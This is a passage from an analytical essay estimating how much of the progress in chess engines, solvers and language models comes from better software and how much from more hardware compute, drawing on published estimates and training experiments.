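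More time would rarely have helped the old solvers. They took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, and solved the others in under 2 hours or not at all. For many problems, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore extremely large or, in practice, undefined. Some of the gain may be specific to these test collections, because solver companies had spent years tuning their products on them.

### Chess programs

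Elo ratings predict results between chess players or programs. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. Christiano (2021) proposed two handicap matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for running them. In the first, the old program plays on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter reduces the new program's computing power until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program plays on a modern computer, and the experimenter increases the old program's computing power until it catches up. The first match measures the compute-equivalent gain at the old scale, and the second measures it at the new scale. If the second gain is larger, programmers have adapted their software to bigger computers.

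In the LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) reported that the 2013 version of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Good desktop processors became only 8 times as fast in those years.

For a longer comparison, hippke used Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s. On a modern processor, it played 1,911 games against the 2021 Stockfish, drawing 18 and winning none. That puts it about 941 rating points behind, with an uncertainty of 63. Rebel's rating was 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, and its calculated rating on the modern machine is 2,689. About 200 times as much computing therefore raised its rating by only 274 points, or 23% of the total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern processor.

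Robert Hyatt had reached the opposite conclusion in 2010 about Crafty, a chess program he wrote. In *Final results*, which he posted on the TalkChess forum as bob, he compared the 1995 version with the then-current one on the same hardware, in runs of about 30,000 games, and found a software gain of 360 points. When he halved the 1995 version's normal time, it lost 76 points, and when he halved the time again, it lost another 88. Computers had become about 1,000 times as fast since 1995, or ten doublings, so he credited hardware with 800 points, at 80 per doubling.

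Kai Laskos tested more programs in *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years*. He took five leading programs from 1987 to 2017 and played each against the next in 100-game matches on a single modern processor core. He estimated the hardware gains separately.

| Comparison | Period | Software gain | Hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt: two versions of Crafty | 1995–2010 | 360 | 800 (extrapolated) |
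| Laskos: five leading programs | 1987–2017 | 1,250 | 620 (estimated) |
| hippke: Rebel 6 and Stockfish | 1994–2021 | 941 | 274 |

These results disagree less than they seem to. Crafty was competitive with the best programs in the mid-1990s, but Hyatt acknowledged that by 2010 it was 200 to 300 points behind them, so its software gain understates what chess programmers had achieved. Hyatt also counted the benefit of six processor cores, while Laskos counted one. To reach his 800 points, Hyatt measured two doublings and assumed that the other eight were worth about the same. In a comment on Christiano's post, hippke wrote that a doubling can be worth 300 points on a very slow machine and only 30 after about ten more doublings. With returns falling like that, the share due to hardware depends on when the comparison starts and how long it runs.

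A new program on an old machine is the hardest pairing to test. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) matched a new program on a smartphone against a 2006 program on a desktop about 50 times as fast, and the phone won 5–1. The match lasted only six games, and Silver's employer, ChessBase, was selling the new program. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) took a more systematic approach, simulating old computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine. At the simulated speed of a 1994 desktop, Stockfish 8 played at about Kasparov's level in his 1997 match against Deep Blue.

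These simulations suggest that hardware and software interact. Stockfish 8's rating fell from about 3,400 points to 2,850 when its computing power was cut by a factor of about 1,500, which is 52 points per halving. Rebel, an older program, gained about 36 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 therefore appears to gain more from each doubling, though the comparison mixes different rating lists and ranges of speed. The gap between old and new programs was also smaller on very slow machines, where, as hippke put it, "you can't do very much, no matter what algorithm you have".

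Programs built around neural networks did worse on slow machines. By hippke's estimate, Leela Chess Zero would reach about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 would need only half as much compute to play that well. These figures exclude training, and a commenter on Christiano's post points out that training such a network on twenty-year-old processors is implausible. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, so some of the "software" gain in hippke's 2021 tests came from computing done in advance on modern hardware.

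### Four fields compared

| Field | Combinations tested | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | All four | Positive; the averages exceed both the sum and the product |
| Digit network | Old methods on both machines, new methods on the laptop | Close to none at the size used in 1989 |
| Optimisation | All but new solvers on the old computer | Not measurable; possibly weaker than it used to be |
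| Chess | All four, but the old machines partly by simulation | Probably positive in Elo points |

Most of the early programs tested on modern machines did not improve enormously, as they should have if they had lacked only computing power. Grasp solved three more problems, the 1989 network read digits no better, and Rebel still had almost no chance against Stockfish. Siege and perhaps Crafty are exceptions. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the hardware explanation, at least for programs from the late 1980s onwards. Nobody has run a comparable test on the programs of the 1960s and 1970s, which had even less computing power.

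The evidence for reinforcement is more mixed. It appears strongest in satisfiability and chess, where a program searches through possibilities and a better method lets it use extra time on more promising ones. In optimisation, some of the best new methods remove the search, which leaves little work for additional cores. Only the digit network here resembles today's AI in being mostly learned, and it is far too small to show whether the same holds for large models. Experiments that swap training data and model designs at larger scales are more informative on that question.

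### Finding the new methods

Even a complete table can't show whether anyone would have come up with the new program on the old machine.

In *Progress in 30 years*, one reader objected that some of the software progress Laskos measured was due to hardware, because faster computers let programmers test a change in thousands of games. Laskos replied that programmers could have run very fast test games in the 1980s, and that it was their own fault if they waited until about 2005. He has a point, but a very fast game on a slow computer examines few positions, and a change that helps in such games may not help in serious ones. At a minute per game, one processor can play 30,000 games in about three weeks. A processor 1,000 times slower would need 57 years to examine as many positions.

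In another discussion, *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, Hyatt made the same objection as that reader, writing that faster hardware "allowed improvements in software that were not feasible" before. Another participant noted that programmers now tune their programs in extremely short games on fast computers, and that these games involve about as much computing as a normal game did twenty years ago. The programs are therefore very well tuned for old machines. When such a program plays well on a 1990s computer, the whole improvement counts as software in the experiment, even though the tuning relied on newer hardware.

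The same difficulty affects Karpathy's result. His final recipe would have taken almost twelve days to run on the Sun, so a researcher in 1989 could have tried about thirty variations a year. On the laptop, thirty runs take less than three hours. Karpathy also already knew which changes were worth trying, because other researchers had spent 33 years finding them on faster and faster machines.

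## Statistical estimates of the share due to software

In chess or on a tiny digit-recognition network, researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software by swapping programs and machines. Nobody has trained a 2014 language model with as much compute as a 2023 model, so estimates for modern AI mostly rely on published records of each model's performance, training compute and release date. Some studies track how the compute needed to reach a fixed result falls over the years. Others fit an equation relating performance, compute and date across many models.

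### The compute needed to match AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used public code to train image networks newer than AlexNet until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They calculated the total operations used to train each network by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in a pass and the number of passes.

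The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0, the best network at the end of the period, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimate that Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, produced an 11-fold hardware gain over the same period.

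The method needs few assumptions, but the result depends on details of training. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the learning rate fell for the later networks, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient.

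### An equation for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a known formula for how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as the model and its training data grow:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate from data. To represent better software, they replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the date:

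effective data = D × e^(g × years)

If the effective amount of training data grows at a continuous rate g of 0.7 per year, one token is as useful as two were a year earlier. Effective model size grows at its own rate. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the sum of the two growth rates is the rate at which software increases effective compute.

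They fitted the equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using the models' results on standard collections of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Its preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and combining several versions of the equation gives 7.5. An earlier draft of the paper gave 8.4.

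At one halving every 7.5 months, the software gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Some later papers quote this figure for 2012 to 2023. It is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They are also inconsistent about how much training compute grew, giving about a million-fold in their text and 17-million-fold in their chart. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth at ten-million-fold.

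### Dividing the credit

One way to divide the credit is to count factors of ten. Software's gain of 22,000 times is 4.3 factors of ten and compute's gain of ten million times is 7, so software gets about 38% of the credit and compute about 62%.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the improvements in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. In the invented puzzle example from the beginning, the hourly scores were 10 with neither improvement, 30 with the new machine, 40 with the new program and 90 with both. The new machine adds 20 puzzles if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, for an average of 35. The new program adds 30 or 60, for an average of 45. The two averages add up to the full increase of 80.

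Ho and colleagues used this method to estimate that larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement in language models, and better algorithms for 5–40%. The software share depends heavily on which models they compared. The shares below are rough, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Comparison | Larger models and datasets | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 57% | 44% |
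| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| 2018 Transformer to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Software's estimated share is larger in image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a similar equation to ImageNet results and found that algorithms mattered about as much as compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of the progress to each and 10% to larger datasets.

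Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, that rate implies a gain of about 650-fold, compared with the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured on the same dataset. The two results are compatible only because the wide interval includes Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months.

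Shapley values can't show whether hardware and software reinforce each other. In the puzzle example, the two improvements together add 30 puzzles more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method assigns half of those 30 to each.

### Newer estimates

The estimates described so far cover only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now do much more after that phase, such as training models to reason through problems, and newer studies are designed to include at least some of the progress from this later work.

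Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, in which Meta had trained models of different sizes with the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Software therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

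Small changes in k change the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. The estimate is a factor of about 4 per year with k from the Llama 2 family alone, and about 20 with k from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 to 50.

Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, went back to measuring how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, he found each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through these models. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold in an average using his own weights. Taking other studies into account, his overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

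In Scher's individual trend lines, the compute needed to reach a given score falls by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold per year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less about a week later. Nobody thinks software improved that much in a week. One commenter suspected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16-fold per year while the weighted average fell only to 44-fold. The commenter accepted this but still thought that such scattered slopes showed the method was unreliable.

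Scher measured how quickly developers can catch up with a result others have already achieved. Catching up is probably easier than improving the best models, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output, so his figures shouldn't replace the others in forecasts of how fast the leading models will improve.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every seven months. Within two families of models, ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce the trend. It grew roughly fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for software, with a 95% interval of about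 2 to 37.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His own guess is tenfold a year, including post-training, though he cautioned that it could easily change.

| Source | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 | 1.5–64, after an update to the data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
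| Scher, 2025 | 20 (overall guess) | 2–200 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 (overall guess) | 2–50 |

Some of the ranges are 80% intervals and others are 95% intervals, but any figure from 2 to 37 falls within the range in every row.

Reports from later in 2026 mostly repeat these numbers and add little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60, citing Scher and Ho.

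Prices provide a more independent check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on the price customers pay to run openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). This rate is close to the 2024 estimate for training, although software that makes a model cheaper to run doesn't always make it cheaper to train.

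### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 equation uses the date as a stand-in for software quality, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that software quality differs between laboratories, and that the differences are probably related to how much compute and data each laboratory uses.

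Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and that each year compute grows fourfold and software improves threefold. A big laboratory uses ten times as much compute as a small one, and its software is also twice as good, so its model scores 13 points higher. A researcher who knows only the compute and the date will conclude that ten times the compute is worth 13 points. The researcher will therefore overestimate how much compute growth contributes to each year's progress, and will estimate that software improves only 1.7-fold a year.

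If the big laboratory instead has software half as good as the small one's, its lead shrinks to 7 points, compute looks less useful than it is, and software seems to improve almost ninefold a year.

If laboratories with more compute also have better software, the estimates are too low. Whitfill found both a positive and a negative correlation between compute and software quality plausible. The best engineers may work at the laboratories with the most compute, but a laboratory with excellent software may need less compute to stay ahead.

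Whitfill had one piece of evidence that the estimates are too high. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit. If this bias explains the whole difference, software progress is about nine times slower than they estimated, and the halving time is about six years instead of eight months. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

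The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues largely avoids the problem by estimating the value of compute within families of models that share the same software, but its estimate rests on only twelve models. Whitfill and colleagues used the same approach on Llama 3.1 and one new family, Qwen 2.5. Their result of 3.5 times a year is close to the 2024 estimate that Whitfill had criticised, and even the bottom of their interval, about twofold a year, is far faster than a halving every six years. A ninefold error in the 2024 figure therefore looks unlikely, though the result doesn't prove that figure right, because Whitfill and colleagues included post-training and studied more recent models.

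### Better data counted as better algorithms

These studies usually describe their results as "algorithmic progress", but they can't separate better algorithms from better training data. If developers remove junk from their training text and the model then learns as much from half the tokens, the equation shows the same gain as if they had found a better way to learn from the original text. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, and Anson Ho now thinks better data may account for most of the measured progress.

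Better data still counts as software progress in the sense used here, so the objection doesn't change how credit is divided between hardware and software. But a high rate of software progress may not mean that researchers are discovering many new algorithms.

Some gains from data also involve hidden compute. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Training both models took 103% as much compute as training BERT alone.

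Ho and colleagues' main 2025 estimate left out models trained with the help of a larger one. Scher objected that developers often don't disclose whether they trained a model this way, and that followers can use existing models to catch up. His objection is reasonable for his question, but when dividing credit between hardware and software, leaving out the larger model's training overstates software's contribution.

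### Why these equations can't detect an interaction

Hernandez and Brown write that hardware and software gains "multiply". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth of 1.5-fold a year from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from spending and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold. Multiplying the figures is convenient, but none of the studies tested whether the gains really multiply.

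In the 2025 equation, better software raises b but leaves k unchanged, so the lines for old and new software are parallel on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. The equation therefore implies that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. If the true saving grows with scale, the fit still produces a single figure. Ho and colleagues recognised this in 2025 but didn't have enough data to test it.

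Their 2024 equation has almost the same restriction. They used it to estimate the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain as 8.4 at 10²² FLOP and 9.6 at 10²⁵. The gain hardly changes over this thousandfold increase in compute, mainly because the equation represents the Transformer as a fixed percentage reduction in loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gain changed much more over a far smaller range of compute.

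In 2024, Ho and colleagues tried more flexible versions of the equation, in which the exponents α and β could change over time, letting the gain depend on scale. These predicted the left-out models about as well as the simpler version, so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

The data are uninformative about software's share of progress because compute and software improved together. Suppose an old model used one unit of compute and a new one used ten million. The new software might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20,000 at every scale, or by a factor of 10 at one unit of compute and 20,000 at ten million. Both explanations predict the same scores for the two existing models. They make different predictions for the old method with far more compute and the new method with very little, so researchers have to train those models to find out which explanation is right.

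## Training experiments that test when better methods pay off

Training experiments let researchers control what changes between runs. But researchers can afford to train models with both an old method and a new one at several sizes only if the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

### How a gain can grow with compute

A language model's loss has a floor, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The part above the floor is the reducible error, and in most experiments it shrinks as a power of the compute, C. Suppose the reducible error is

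A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one.

The exponents a and b determine how quickly each error falls. Let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old method's result:

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute.

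For example, let A = 2, a = 0.05, B = 10 and b = 0.1. Then f(C) = 0.2¹⁰ × C^0.5, or roughly √C / 10⁷. The new method needs about a tenth of the compute to match what the old method achieves with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and about a thousandth to match what the old method achieves with 10²⁰ FLOP. Below about 10¹⁴ FLOP, the new method is worse.

### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. They tuned the size of the weight updates separately for each design. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

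The LSTM's reducible error fell with compute as C^(−0.067) and the modern Transformer's as C^(−0.093). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9 times for each tenfold increase. This is why the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Switching to the Transformer and adding compute thus achieved more together than the product of their separate gains, which meets the stricter test for reinforcement without extrapolating beyond the experiments.

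The researchers then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget. They estimate that even an early Transformer has a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM at that scale.

They found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 puts most of any extra compute into the model, so ten times the compute makes the model 5.4 times as large and the training text 1.9 times as long. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, the same increase makes the model about 2.8 times as large and the text about 3.5 times as long. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching rules from published formulas and did not train models to measure it. They estimate that switching reduces the compute needed by a factor of only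 about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7 at the 2023 budget.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, counted in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published results. Better data, untested improvements and errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

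Progress was much slower for anyone with a small computer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would deliver in ten years.

The scale-dependent share may be larger than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which that gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

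### Improvements that overlap

To measure smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each main operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
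| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The 2017 Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-fashioned one, not the 3.55 times they would expect from multiplying the separate gains. With the switch from the LSTM included, the gain was 7.9 times against a predicted 21.7, as mentioned earlier.

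Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Testing components one at a time can therefore make each look more important than it was. The size of the overlap is uncertain. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines raises the figure from 1.33 to 2.7, which is still below the prediction.

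### Progress depends on the baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on which old method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method from the worked example and keeps buying more compute without improving the method. Its first model matches what the old method could do with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a later one matches what the old method could do with 10²⁰ FLOP. The laboratory's software gain rises from 10-fold to 1,000-fold when measured against the old method, but is zero when measured against the method it was already using.

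Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at the assumed factor of two.

This makes it harder to divide credit between hardware and software. Some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions may come from running one invention, the Transformer, on larger machines. The Transformer was still necessary, because the extra compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs. But fast past progress measured against an LSTM does not imply that researchers will soon find something better than the Transformer.

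It also affects which ideas researchers notice. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method with a better exponent may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small trial. Forethought adds that more compute makes such a method easier to recognise. In its example, a badly written Transformer on today's machines might be only 100 times, rather than 1,000 times, as efficient as an LSTM, but researchers could not overlook the advantage.

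### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data. Anson Ho thinks better data may explain most of the measured progress, partly because of an argument by Beren Millidge, who has worked on training language models. Millidge notes that Qwen3 has nearly the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to larger training sets that more closely match the tasks people test. He suggests training models with old and new recipes on both old and new datasets, and says he would bet that the datasets matter more.

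In September 2026, researchers published an experiment much like this one. They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, included the model's design, the rule for adjusting its weights and other training settings. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models with the combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

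At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with a factor of 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

The researchers also concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. They fitted the scores from all 49 combinations with a simple sum of one term for the recipe and one for the dataset, which explained 88% of the variation. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because a simple sum also explains 94% of the variation in the invented puzzle table near the beginning, where the joint gain was far larger than the sum of the separate ones. They also trained each combination only once, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

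Their estimates in units of compute suggest that the gains overlap. If gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But when the researchers compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Better data and better recipes may partly solve the same problems, or the difference may come from noise in the tests. These figures give no sign that new recipes needed new data to work.

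This result need not contradict that of Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the progress to a new model design, because the two experiments cover different periods and measure different things. The second experiment starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the largest gain in the first table. In a reply to Millidge's post, one of Gundlach's coauthors explained that their gains refer to loss, not to performance on tests. Training on material that resembles exam questions can raise exam scores a lot while hardly improving the prediction of ordinary web pages.

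The researchers who ran the data experiment think changes to model design still mattered, chiefly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. In big training runs, the adjustments to the weights can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and a calculation can become too slow to finish. Many innovations of the period removed such obstacles. Even in the experiment's small runs, the researchers' version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on one dataset.

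If an old recipe fails completely above a certain size, a small experiment will miss most of the new recipe's value. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the new recipe might save a factor of 3.7 in compute, while at 10²⁵ the old one might not work at all, which would leave the gain undefined. This is a plausible explanation of why large models became possible, but none of the experiment's runs was large enough to test it.

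The value of better data may instead shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text does more harm. A large model can learn from more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little text that it must train on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The 12.0-fold gain from data could therefore be much smaller for leading models, although that figure includes the benefit of larger datasets as well as cleaner ones.

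### Methods that need scale and methods that don't

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models would keep improving if developers could not get more powerful hardware. They divided methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They tested this division by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the standard model.

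| Change | Expected to depend on scale? | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which stores fewer keys and values | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some pairs of tokens | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation, a way of rescaling numbers | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

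The first two methods made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. The other methods helped at both sizes, so some progress is evidently possible without more compute. But their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. By the formula above, a gain that shrinks with scale is just as scale-dependent as one that grows. If the gain kept shrinking like this, these improvements would soon be worth very little, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

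Some of the decline may come from the short training runs. Both models trained for 50,000 steps, while the full-size model normally needs about 600,000, so a method that mainly speeds up early learning could look better than it is. The figures for multi-query and sparse attention are also doubtful. In the larger model, both finished with a lower loss than the standard model, so by the researchers' own definition their gains should be at least 1.

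Sanderson and colleagues also found much less overlap between improvements than Gundlach and colleagues did. The separate gains of layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added components to an old design, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one. If mismatched parts cause the overlap, as in the Model T comparison, that difference could explain the disagreement. The two groups also tested different components.

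Both groups found that most individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and both consider the Transformer the main exception. Sanderson and colleagues put its gain at 20- to 50-fold, based on the translation results in the original Transformer paper.

### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers now often use reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of answer that succeeded more likely. Scores on such problems can't rise for ever, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

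pass rate = R + (K − R) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

R is the initial pass rate, K is the ceiling it approaches, M is the compute at which half of the improvement has occurred, and s is the steepness of the curve. If one method has a ceiling of 52% and another has a ceiling of 61%, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined for pass rates between those ceilings.

Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61% by using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, which reduced small mismatches between the programs that generate answers and those that train the model. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, most of them on a model with 8 billion weights.

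Several training choices that looked worse in short runs gave better results in long ones. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the maximum performance it could reach. Larger batches of problems had the same effect.

Khatri and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to the first part of a run and predicting the rest. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. This prediction is much better evidence than a good fit alone, but it covers only a doubling of compute.

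Each component's contribution again depended on the others. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reverted them one at a time. Most reversions hardly moved the ceiling and mainly affected how fast the model approached it. The 32-bit fix, which had helped greatly in the basic recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once the rest of the new recipe was in place, though it did help a larger mixture-of-experts model.

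Reinforcement learning also seems to work better on stronger models. With the same recipe, the larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after pre-training closely predicts its score after reinforcement learning, and that the relationship gets tighter as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning depends on the strength of the starting model because training can only reward successes if the model sometimes succeeds. It considers the evidence suggestive but inconclusive, partly because nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning across many scales.

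The results may not carry over to other kinds of tasks, because Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics, with some programming. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that predictable scaling does not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

### From small runs to large models

The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' main comparison had 29 million weights, while Beam has 501 billion. Their LSTM runs stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating the trend to roughly 100,000 times more compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this kind of extrapolation heroic and noted that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale.

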